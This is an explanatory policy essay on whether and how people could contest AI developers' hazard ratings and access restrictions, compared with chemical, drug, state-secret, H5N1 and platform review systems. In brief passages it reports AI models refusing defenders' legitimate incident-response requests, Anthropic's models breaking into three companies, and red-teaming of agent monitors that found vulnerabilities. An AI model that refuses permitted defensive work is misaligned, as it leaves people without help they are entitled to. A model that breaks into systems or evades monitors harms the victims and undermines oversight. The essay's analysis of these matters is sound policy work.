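| Contract | Customers with a relevant promise | Broken promises of access | Broken promises about testing or safety |
| Competition law | Harmed businesses and government enforcers | Refusals by a monopolist; agreements between rivals | None |
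| Whistleblower law | Employees who suffer retaliation | Very little | Indirectly, through the evidence they report |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Mainly the Commerce Secretary, attorneys general and developers | Government orders only | Imminent catastrophic risk; inadequate protections that a verifier reports |
| White House accord | Nobody in court | None | None |

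## How do other fields let people contest a hazard rating or restriction?

Some fields give people a formal way to dispute hazard ratings and safety restrictions, including those that a private company sets for itself. Under EU chemicals law, companies first rate the hazards of their own products, much as AI developers do with their models. US medicines law deals with drug makers that cite safety as a reason not to sell. A US government panel reviews the government's secrecy decisions, and in 2012 government advisers reconsidered whether journals should print the details of a dangerous virus. The EU also makes online platforms explain and reconsider the limits they put on users.

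### Chemicals in the EU

Under an EU regulation of 2008, a company that makes or imports a chemical must usually classify its hazards itself. It compares the available evidence with legal criteria for each type of hazard, such as flammability or cancer. It then sends the result to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which publishes it in an inventory where anyone can see if companies have rated the same substance differently. Companies whose ratings differ must make every effort to agree, but they may not succeed. Under amendments passed in 2024, a company that rates a substance less severely than others do must also give its reasons.

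These chemical hazard classifications describe what a substance can do, regardless of how likely anyone is to be exposed to it. OpenAI similarly classifies a model with its refusals largely removed. Separate rules limit who may buy or use a chemical.

For serious hazards such as cancer, the EU can replace companies' own ratings of a chemical with an official one. A national authority usually proposes the rating, though a company can too. The European Chemicals Agency invites comments from anyone, and its Committee for Risk Assessment, a panel of scientists, gives an opinion on the evidence. The European Commission then decides, and every company must use the official rating, which can be stricter or milder than what companies had chosen. A company that later finds evidence against the rating can ask a national authority to propose a change.

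Companies can also go to court, as they did over titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paints, medicines, foods and toys. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), a French agency proposed in 2016 to classify the pigment as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's committee preferred a lower category, suspected carcinogen, and in 2019 the Commission adopted that rating for powders containing at least 1% of particles no wider than 10 micrometres. Companies had until 1 October 2021 to change their labels, according to Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*.

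Manufacturers, importers, suppliers and industrial users of the pigment sued. They could bring a case more easily than the clementine importer in *Plaumann*, because the EU's treaty now relaxes the test for challenging general rules that take effect without further measures. A challenger must show that such a rule affects it directly, but no longer has to show that the rule affects it differently from everyone else.

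The case turned on one experiment, the Heinrich study, as ALTIUS's *Titanium dioxide* explains. Rats that breathed in the powder had developed lung tumours. But lungs can clear only so much dust, and an overloaded lung may develop tumours because of the amount of dust rather than what the dust is made of. If the rats' lungs were badly overloaded, the study was poor evidence about titanium dioxide. The committee therefore had to estimate how much space the powder took up:

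volume = mass / density

The committee used the standard density of a single particle and concluded that the overload was acceptable. However, very small titanium dioxide particles clump together with gaps between them, so a clump is less dense than a single particle. If clumping halves the density, the same mass fills twice the volume. The committee may therefore have underestimated the overload and trusted the study too much.

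In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification, holding that the Commission had made a manifest error in accepting the study as reliable. France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had replaced the scientists' assessment with their own. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice agreed on that point but still upheld the annulment. It held that judges could not decide whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that requires a scientific assessment. But it also found that the committee had not considered how clumping might affect the overload, and so had not taken all the relevant factors into account.

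These two kinds of review are hard to separate. To fault the committee for ignoring clumping, the judges first had to accept that clumping mattered, which is also a scientific judgment, though not a very controversial one. The campaign group foodwatch called the ruling contradictory in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* and warned that it could invite more industry challenges. The court's legal adviser, the Advocate General, had recommended a different result.

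The General Court had also ruled that the pigment had no intrinsic property of causing cancer, since the tumours depended on how much dust collected in the lungs. The Court of Justice did not need to decide whether this was right. A similar question arises when an AI model finds software flaws only inside a well-designed scanner, because one could attribute the ability to either.

The companies had to keep the warning labels during the appeal. In principle an appeal to the Court of Justice doesn't suspend a judgment, but when the General Court annuls a regulation, the annulment takes effect only if the appeal fails. According to eco-INSTITUT (2025), a German testing laboratory, the labelling duty ended with the August judgment. The companies had won in the General Court more than two and a half years earlier. The court had no power to choose a new rating. Companies went back to classifying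 the pigment themselves, and the Commission can propose an official classification again if the committee first deals with the clumping.

### Medicines in the US

For some drugs with serious risks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a safety programme that limits who may prescribe, dispense or receive them. One example is thalidomide, which treats leprosy and a type of cancer but causes severe birth defects. These limits protect patients, but they also give the drug's maker a reason to turn buyers away.

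A company that wants to sell a cheaper generic copy of a drug has to test it against the original, and may need thousands of doses of the original to do so. It can usually buy these from a wholesaler, but if distribution is restricted, it has to ask the brand company, which loses sales once the copy reaches the market. A bill before the U.S. Congress (2019) cited testimony by a senior FDA official that some manufacturers had refused to sell samples because of these safety programmes, and that others had cited distribution limits they had adopted themselves.

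The law already forbade companies to use the safety programmes to block generics. But the Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* points out that it gave generic makers no right to sue over violations and gave the FDA no process for enforcing the ban. An earlier bill included an explicit duty to supply samples, but Congress left it out of the final version. Generic makers could still sue under competition law, but they would have to prove an unlawful refusal to deal, which is difficult.

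The CREATES Act, which became law in December 2019, gave generic drug makers a simpler claim. If the drug is under a strict safety programme, the generic maker must first apply to the FDA for authorisation. For tests that don't involve people, the generic maker must agree to any conditions the FDA considers necessary, according to Covington's *CREATES Act Becomes Law* (2020). For trials on people, the FDA checks that the plan protects participants about as well as the safety programme would. The authorisation must state that the brand company will not violate the programme by supplying the samples. The act also shields the brand company from liability if the generic maker handles the drug carelessly during testing.

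If the brand company still doesn't supply the drug, the generic maker can sue in federal court. Arent Fox's *Congress CREATES a New Action to Combat Drug Approval Delays* explains that it must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each point is more likely true than not. It has to show that:

- it holds the FDA's authorisation, if the drug requires one, and has given it to the brand company;
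- it asked in writing to buy the samples and waited 31 days;
- it still doesn't have enough of the drug on fair commercial terms.

The U.S. Code's *Actions for delays of generic drugs and biosimilar biological products* defines fair terms as a price no higher than the latest wholesale list price, on-time delivery and no extra conditions. Without this definition, a company could agree to sell and then ask for a prohibitive price.

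The brand company can defend itself by showing that it no longer makes or markets the drug and has no stock to supply, that the generic maker could have bought the drug from a wholesaler without restriction, or that it made a prompt and fair offer that the generic maker didn't accept. It can't argue that the drug is too dangerous to hand over, because the FDA has already dealt with that question.

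If the generic maker wins, the court orders the brand company to supply the samples without delay and pay the legal costs. If the brand company had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court can also order it to pay an amount large enough to deter others, up to the revenue the drug earned during the delay. Without this payment, a company could profit from refusing even if it was certain to lose, because it would keep the market until the court ruled.

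The act gives less protection to restrictions that a company imposes on its own initiative. According to FDA's *Access to Product Samples*, a generic maker needs no authorisation for a drug without a strict safety programme. If a company has chosen to restrict such a drug, the generic maker can make a written request for samples straight away and then go to court.

Early results suggest that the act works, at least for companies that use it. Pink Sheet's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the FDA had issued 60 authorisations and refused two, and that it has 120 days to review a request. These figures don't show how many companies then received their samples. In the first lawsuit under the act, the generic maker Teva sought samples of Galafold, a treatment for the rare Fabry disease. Pink Sheet reports that Teva dropped the case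 after the manufacturer, Amicus, agreed to supply them. No judge therefore had to interpret the act.

Patients and doctors who find a safety programme too strict, and anyone who thinks a drug is too easy to get, can file a citizen petition, which formally asks the FDA to change its rules or decisions. The FDA must respond within 180 days, but it can reply that it needs more time. The CREATES Act does not help any of these people.

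### US state secrets

In the US government, authorised officials decide whether to classify information, which means keeping it secret, and how strictly. They label it Top Secret if its release could reasonably be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and use two lower levels for less serious damage. Over-classifying information is the equivalent of over-restricting an AI model. The presidential order governing the system tells officials not to classify information if they have significant doubt about the need for it.

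Government employees and contractors with access to classified information can challenge its classification. *Classification Challenges*, a page from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), states that people who believe in good faith that a classification is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and that agencies may not retaliate. They can also argue that unclassified information should be classified. A challenger doesn't have to offer proof and may simply ask why the information is or isn't classified. If the agency rejects the challenge, or gives no initial answer within 120 days, the challenger can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP).

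Insiders formally challenged US government classification decisions 721 times in the 2017 fiscal year, 24% less than the year before, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). FAS's *Self Correcting* reports that 17.5% of challenges succeeded in 2016. It adds that many defence agencies reported no challenges, and that defence officials said they relied more on informal ones. Promising people protection from retaliation may not be enough to make them question their own employer.

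Outsiders have a different procedure under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010). Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified document for release if they describe it well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort. They don't have to prove that releasing it would be safe, which would be hard for someone who has never read it. If the agency refuses, they can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). They can also go to the panel if the agency takes too long. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that agencies rarely answer within a year. A small group of researchers files most of the appeals.

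The panel's members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the president's national security staff. The CIA can join when its information is in dispute. The members can read the documents, and they decide by majority vote, so the agency that classified a document cannot alone block its release. An agency head can still appeal to the president.

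The panel has often overruled agencies. From 1996 to the 2015 fiscal year it reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, including 694 in full, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). For later years, ISCAP (2019) and ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) give these results:

| Fiscal year | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret as before | Appeals still waiting |
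|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 1,250 |
| 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 1,286 |
| 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | About 1,200 |

The panel released all or part of 77% of the documents in 2018, 53% in 2019 and 79% in 2024. These figures suggest that agencies are slow to notice when secrecy is no longer necessary. They don't show how often agencies classify documents wrongly, because experienced researchers choose which refusals to appeal, and many of the documents are decades old, so the danger may have passed since an official first classified them.

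The panel's main weakness is delay. It had 221 appeals waiting in 2010 and about 1,200 in 2024. That year it decided 14 and closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn. At that rate, it would take about 21 years to clear the backlog, even if it received no new appeals. One of the appeals it decided in 2024 dated from 2014 and concerned documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961. The agency had kept them entirely secret, and the panel released them all. Information stays classified until the panel rules, so an agency can keep it secret for years even if it eventually loses the appeal.

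In 2024 the panel ruled on only one challenge from an insider, someone at the National Security Agency. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret. A reviewer of an AI restriction could likewise keep the overall rating but narrow what it covers.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*.

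The US government had helped fund the work and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to order this, but the journals held the papers back while the government looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments.

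The scientists had no formal right of appeal. Many flu researchers publicly objected that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the government asked the board to review them again.

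The new versions contained clearer evidence about the danger. Fouchier explained that his ferrets had not died when they caught the virus through the air, though many people had thought that the virus spread easily and killed them. The government had also struggled to find a lawful and practical way to share the details only with selected scientists, which weakened the case for that compromise. On 30 March 2012 the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

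Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, then wrote to the government, alleging that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. He complained that the board had heard mostly from people with an interest in publication and too little from independent experts. Officials rejected the charge. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the new evidence or a one-sided presentation had persuaded most members, because the board met largely in private.

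Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government required him to get an export licence to send it to *Science*. The dispute took four to six months from the board's first recommendation to publication, far less than most appeals to ISCAP, partly because the scientists could answer the reviewers' concerns directly. People who feared the research had no equivalent way to reopen the second vote, and doing so after publication would have achieved little because a published method can't be made secret again.

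### Online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers private companies that enforce their own rules. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user what it did, which rule it applied, which facts it relied on, whether it used automation and how to challenge the decision.

The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the same procedure covers complaints that a platform is too strict or too lax. The user has to argue that the platform misapplied the law or its own terms. The smallest companies are mostly exempt.

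A user who is still dissatisfied can choose an outside dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 for complicated cases. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision. Either side can still go to court. The post stays down or the account stays closed until the platform or a court changes the original decision.

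The European Commission reports that users have contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that the platforms reversed roughly 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

These rates come from users who thought a complaint was worth the trouble, so they overstate how often platforms get decisions wrong. Some of the outside rulings are also defaults, in which the body finds for the user because the platform failed to send it the disputed content. Still, even the platforms' own staff changed millions of decisions on review. Users take far fewer disputes to outside bodies, perhaps because they don't know about them or see little value in a ruling that the platform can ignore.

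### Where the comparisons fail for AI

| | EU chemicals | US medicines (CREATES Act) | US state secrets | H5N1 papers | EU platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates or restricts | Companies; the Commission for official ratings | The FDA, or the brand company on its own initiative | Authorised officials | An advisory board; the journals chose to comply | The platform |
| Who may object | National authorities and companies; anyone can comment on proposals | Generic makers | Insiders with access; anyone, for a named document | Nobody by right; the authors revised their papers | Users and people who report posts |
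| What they need | Scientific evidence; in court, a clear error or an ignored factor | FDA authorisation if required, a written request and proof of non-supply | A good-faith doubt, or a description of the document | New evidence on danger and benefit | An argument that the platform broke the law or its own rules |
| Who decides | The Commission, on scientists' advice; then the EU courts | The FDA on safety; a federal court on supply | The agency, then an interagency panel | The same board, then the government and the journals | The platform, then an outside body or a court |
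| What holds meanwhile | The official rating | The refusal | Secrecy | The papers stay unpublished | The removal or suspension |
| Possible result | A new official rating; a court can only annul | An order to supply, costs and a deterrent payment | Full or partial release | Advice to publish | Reversal, though the outside ruling isn't binding |

These procedures were built for things that change much more slowly than AI models. Titanium dioxide was the same substance in 2025 as in 2016, so a nine-year dispute over it could still end in a useful answer. Anthropic opened a version of Claude Mythos Preview to the public after nine weeks, and Google's general restriction on Gemini 4 Argon lasted 13 days. If a ruling took as long as an ISCAP appeal, hardly anyone would still be using the model. Even a 90-day platform dispute would have ended too late in both cases.

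A correct rating can also become outdated while the model stays the same. A document usually becomes less sensitive with age, which makes ISCAP's work easier. A model may become more dangerous as people build better tools around it, or less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can exploit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, ISCAP rejects an insider's appeal if the same information went through certain other reviews in the past two years. That limit sensibly prevents repeated appeals about an old file, but an AI model's marginal risk could change several times in two years.

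Reviewers of AI models also lack an agreed test. EU law sets out criteria for classifying a chemical as a carcinogen, so the parties to the titanium dioxide case could argue about one number in one study. In a platform dispute, reviewers usually compare a single post with a written rule. AI developers, however, choose their own tests and use thresholds such as "significantly help". The US government ordered benchmarking in June 2026, but Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that it is classified, so it doesn't give outsiders a common test.

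Review is harder without a test, but still possible. ISCAP has no formula for damage to national security and relies on the judgment of people who have read the documents. The H5N1 board had no formula either. Its members changed their advice within about three months and then split over it, which suggests that without a test, the outcome depends heavily on who sits on the panel and whom they hear from.

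The most serious difference is that an AI developer has no general duty to supply its model. The CREATES Act is the closest comparison, since it overrides a private company's refusal, but Congress passed it because it had long wanted generic drugs to compete with expensive brands, and the companies it binds already needed government approval to sell their drugs. No comparable policy entitles a security researcher to Mythos 5. AI also has no regulator to judge whether a given buyer can handle the product safely, as the FDA did for drug samples. A sample is a fixed quantity for a known series of tests, whereas someone with access to a model can keep asking it for new things. However, a developer can monitor that access and end it, which a drug company can't easily do with pills it has sold.

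The other procedures don't create a duty to supply either. No EU court could have made a company sell titanium dioxide. The state secrets system releases information that already belongs to the government, which is accountable to the public in a way that Anthropic and OpenAI are not. In the H5N1 dispute, the researchers wanted to publish their papers and outsiders wanted to stop them, which is the reverse of a dispute over a withheld model. A platform has to apply its terms fairly to existing users, but it can rewrite those terms. An AI developer under the same rules could ban all use of its model for virology, and a virologist could not then claim that the developer had broken its terms.

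## How far should the decision be open to challenge, and by whom?

AI developers have no general duty to supply their models, so any broad right to challenge a restriction or rating would have to come from lawmakers or the developers themselves. Few writers have addressed such a right directly. Most argue about outside audits, government vetting or particular releases, but much of what they say also applies to a right to challenge.

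### The case for leaving the decision to the developer

The developer knows its model best. Its staff have seen the failed tests as well as the published ones, and they can use versions without safeguards. Outsiders may also lack the people to check the developer's work. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

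But developers can miss serious problems in their own systems. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the tools Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that this exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Much of a developer's advantage over outside investigators also comes from controlling access to the model. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, they could not query the model involved. Developers may also know too little about the systems their models could be used against. Bruce Schneier points out in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security) that Anthropic's engineers lack the specialist knowledge to audit medical devices or industrial control systems.

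A developer may also have to act quickly. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, makes a similar point about government vetting. He wants to keep it voluntary and informal because the US "is not ready to have vetting captured by lawyers". Speed is a good reason to let a restriction take effect before anyone reviews it, but not a reason to rule out review afterwards. Lewis also includes dispute resolution among the issues a vetting scheme has to cover.

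Another argument is that the developer bears the liability if something goes wrong, so it already has a reason to be careful. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes a company's incentive as

U = π − χJ

where π is its profit, J is the total harm and χ is the share of that harm the company pays for. If a release would earn $1 billion and cause $5 billion in expected harm, a company that paid for 10% of the harm would still gain $500 million. It would need to bear more than 20% before the release became unprofitable. Liability is even weaker against over-restriction, because a company rarely pays for the software flaws that excluded defenders fail to fix.

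Liability can also make review harder. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that a review could help prove negligence if it showed that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the findings of investigations for this reason. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would protect people who disclose a risk before anyone has fixed it. Lewis cautions that such protection can go too far. A safe harbour could cover the disclosure without excusing the conduct it reveals.

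The developer's ownership of the model is a strong argument against ordering it to serve someone, but a weaker one against asking for its reasons. Giving reasons takes staff time and sacrifices some privacy, but leaves the company in control of its product. The owner's choices also affect people who never wanted to be its customers. Schneier objects that when Anthropic chose its partners for Mythos Preview, it was in effect deciding which parts of the world's critical software got defended first.

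A developer may have to reveal dangerous details to defend its classification, and reviewers can leak or misuse what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 third-party security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

Having the evaluators work under supervision in the developer's offices would reduce this risk. Charnock and colleagues would also let the developer redact sensitive details from the evaluators' report, provided the evaluators state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. So although secrecy is a strong reason not to give the evidence to every rejected applicant, it is a poor reason to keep it from everyone outside the company.

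### Would review make developers less cautious?

A developer that expects critics to attack its cautious ratings might rate its next model less cautiously, test it less thoroughly or publish less about it. Allowing challenges could then make the public less safe even if every ruling on them were correct.

Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave the resulting temptation to rate models too low as one reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026. This supports the idea that ratings respond to costs. But the costs came from Anthropic's own rules, at a time when no outsider could formally challenge its ratings, so leaving ratings to the developer evidently doesn't remove the temptation.

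A rating with few consequences is easier to give honestly but puts less pressure on the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original aim of such policies was to make companies work urgently on protections, since falling short of their own standard would embarrass them. In a discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that Anthropic had never really committed to pausing if it could change the policy at any time.

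OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.3-Codex fits the incentive argument more closely. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution, and without that rating it would have avoided the Midas Project's complaint about missing safeguards. Yet OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical seven months later, so the complaint doesn't seem to have deterred it from high ratings. This is weak reassurance, because the evidence about Astra was much stronger and left less room for a lower rating.

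How much a right of challenge distorts ratings depends on which ratings people can challenge. Suppose a developer is unsure whether to rate a model High or lower, and defending either rating against a challenge would cost it $2 million. If a High rating has a 30% chance of being challenged and a lower one has none, choosing High costs an extra $600,000 on average. If both have a 30% chance, the average cost is the same for either rating.

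The people endangered by an under-classified model rarely know about it, so an equal right to challenge the classification would not give both sides an equal chance to do so. Most challengers would probably seek lower ratings unless some body had the job of looking for ratings that were too low.

Another option is to let users challenge the restriction but not the rating. A developer wanting to keep a restriction would then have a reason to document the danger thoroughly, since a well-supported high rating would be its best defence. It could still avoid a challenge by lifting the restriction, which would be bad if the danger were real.

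Developers might also respond by testing less rigorously. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) warns that a legal duty to disclose test results may have this effect on some companies. Developers can't stop publishing or reporting where the law requires it, but they can write vaguely. Homewood and colleagues fear that reviews of vague commitments would become a box-ticking exercise.

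No study appears to have measured how a right of challenge affects AI developers' ratings. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, but that is evidence about diligence and doesn't show whether ratings would become more or less cautious. The incentive argument is a good reason not to penalise a developer for an honest rating that turns out to be too high, but it doesn't justify exempting ratings from review altogether.

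### The case for outside review

The company that judges a model also profits from selling it. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattack. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, compare developers with aircraft makers and drug companies, which don't have the final say on whether their products are safe. They also point out that Anthropic discovered only months afterwards that its models had broken into three companies, and that the public learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Their remedy is the licensed verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would create.

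Reviewers can have conflicts of interest too, even nonprofit ones. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from companies whose models it tests. She also doubts that a review designed with the industry and run by intelligence agencies would be independent. These are reasons to choose and fund reviewers carefully, but they don't make the developer any more impartial.

A second argument for review is that a few companies decide who gets important capabilities. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) discusses GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that OpenAI offered only to selected "trusted" users. It asks who defines a legitimate user and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. Developers can fairly reply that somebody has to choose the first users of a limited release. Even critics of Anthropic's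 approach partly agree. Schneier thought it sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software, and Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview. The critics' complaint is stronger against choices that last a long time or lack criteria that outsiders can question.

Restrictions can also hurt people who are defending themselves. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack, it had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. According to Commey, commercial AI models refused requests that contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own as a fallback. It did not conclude that the companies should drop their safeguards. The incident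 shows that such refusals can happen when a delay is particularly harmful, though not how often they happen.

The last argument, which Schneier made about Mythos Preview, is that nobody else can replicate the developer's claims. The UK's AISI was able to test that model, but Hatheway reports that organisations without a relationship with the developers often can't get full access.

### Does a restriction deserve more deference because it can be reversed?

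A developer can lift a restriction later, the argument goes, but it can't undo a release. A reviewer should therefore be slower to overrule a decision to restrict a model than a decision to release it.

Once people have downloaded published model weights, the developer can neither take them back nor monitor their use, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. By contrast, a developer can withdraw hosted access, where the model stays on servers the developer controls. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer within hours. Withdrawal prevents further use, but people keep what they have already obtained, such as working attack code or enough answers to train a rival model.

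Restrictions are also only partly reversible. If a criminal exploits a flaw that a defender would have found with access to the model, lifting the restriction later won't undo the damage. Under the rule for weighing errors, these losses count as forgone benefits, and they grow with every month of delay.

Delay is also worth less if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Commey's model gives each group a rate, λ, at which it obtains an adequate substitute. The probability that a group still has none after t years is

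e^(−λt)

Commey uses illustrative annual rates of finding a substitute for the model: 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for the many scattered defenders who lack special access. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders would still have no substitute, so an immediate release would give new capability to a larger share of the defenders. But it would also give new capability to nearly all casual attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model. Comparing defenders with sophisticated attackers favours release, while comparing them with casual attackers favours restriction, so the decision depends on how much each group would do with the model.

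The same model can help to judge how long a head start for defenders should last. It succeeds if selected defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish and τ is the length of the head start in years, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat the attackers if both have unlimited time. The second is the chance that either group finishes before the public release. Suppose defenders need three months on average, so μ is 4 per year, and use Commey's rate for sophisticated attackers.

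| Head start | Probability that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 9 weeks, as for Mythos Preview | 47% |
| 6 months | 74% |
| 1 year | 80% |

Extending the head start from nine weeks to six months adds 27 percentage points, but another six months adds only 6 points, while everyone outside the programme continues to go without the model's benefits. These figures depend on assumed rates that nobody has measured. Commey found that each of four release policies, from tight control to nearly unrestricted weights, was best under some assumptions.

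Real substitutes for restricted models are arriving sooner than they used to. According to AISI figures cited by Commey, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind comparable closed ones in July 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. A restriction therefore deserves the most deference when it is new and covers the release of model weights. It deserves less when the developer could give vetted people hosted access, and even less once others have published a comparable model.

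### Who might bring a challenge?

Users who are refused access want it for their own work. They can often recognise a mistaken block or an unfair rejection, but they know little about what the model could do for someone else. Criminals could also pose as researchers and appeal repeatedly to learn what the filters block. However, vetting can wrongly reject honest applicants whose institutions the developer doesn't know, so their complaints are worth hearing.

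Independent researchers are better placed to detect both errors if they can test the model properly. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) explains that a rigorous inquiry may require access to a company's design decisions and parts of the model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no clear way to settle disagreements about how serious a finding is, even between a developer and evaluators it has hired. Researchers may also exaggerate a finding to attract attention or funding, or soften it to keep their access.

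Competitors have the skill and computing power to check a rival's claims, and their own models for comparison. Amazon, for example, builds its own AI models and reported the jailbreak that led to the order against Fable 5. But a competitor could also use a challenge to delay a rival's product, learn the rival's secrets or gain enough access to copy the model. A reviewer can guard against this by accepting a competitor's evidence without showing the competitor the developer's files.

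Employees may know that a rating ignores bad results, so they are especially useful for detecting under-classification. They could also reveal that a company invented a safety reason for a commercial restriction. Homewood and colleagues explain that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or don't want to endanger their pay. If a release would make everyone's shares more valuable, employees may have a common interest in silence. But an employee who lost an internal argument could use a challenge to reopen it, or leak confidential material in the process.

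The people exposed to the risk collectively have the most at stake, but each of them usually has too small a stake, and too little information, to investigate a rating. They would need a representative, such as a consumer body or a watchdog group. Newman and colleagues want government, academia and civil society to help set the thresholds, which would give the public a say in how much risk is acceptable without requiring it to assess test results. A group that opposed AI in general could abuse the right to challenge by contesting every release. Lewis believes much of the debate already exaggerates the risks.

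Regulators can demand evidence that other challengers can't get. In principle they can detect both over-classification and under-classification, but they may pay more attention to under-classification because they are likely to face more blame for a disaster than for a drug that was never discovered. They may also have political motives. After the conflict between Anthropic and the Trump administration, the Stimson Center warned that governments can use safety measures to punish companies as well as to protect the public.

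Foreign governments have to protect people and infrastructure that a model could harm, and their hospitals and banks may depend on access to it. They can find dangers in local systems that an American developer wouldn't test. But some would want the model for espionage, or would use a safety complaint to protect their own companies. Foreign governments also have little influence over American decisions. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics into national security. The Stimson Center says that countries that can't rely on access may turn to Chinese models instead.

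### Reasons, review and reversal

A right to challenge a decision could mean three things. A right to reasons would require the developer to explain what danger it found, what kind of evidence it has and why a narrower limit wouldn't be enough. A right to independent review would let someone else examine that evidence and publish a conclusion. A right to reversal would let the reviewer change the decision.

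When the government cut off Fable 5, Krikorian asked mainly for reasons and independent checks. These demands apply less directly to a company's decision, because a company lacks the state's power to stop everyone from using a model. But a company could meet most of his demands without giving up control.

Given what each challenger knows and how it might abuse the process, a reasonable division of these rights would be:

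| Challenger | Reasons | Independent review | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused users | For their own refusal | When many have the same complaint, or delay would do serious harm | Of their own refusal |
| Researchers | A summary of the evidence | When they bring new evidence | No |
| Competitors | Only what is public | They can submit evidence | No |
| Employees | The full internal reasoning | Yes, confidentially | No |
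| People exposed to the risk | A public summary | Through a representative body | No |
| Regulators | Everything relevant | They can order it | Under a published standard, with an appeal |
| Foreign governments | A confidential summary | Through a trusted testing institute | Only under their own laws |

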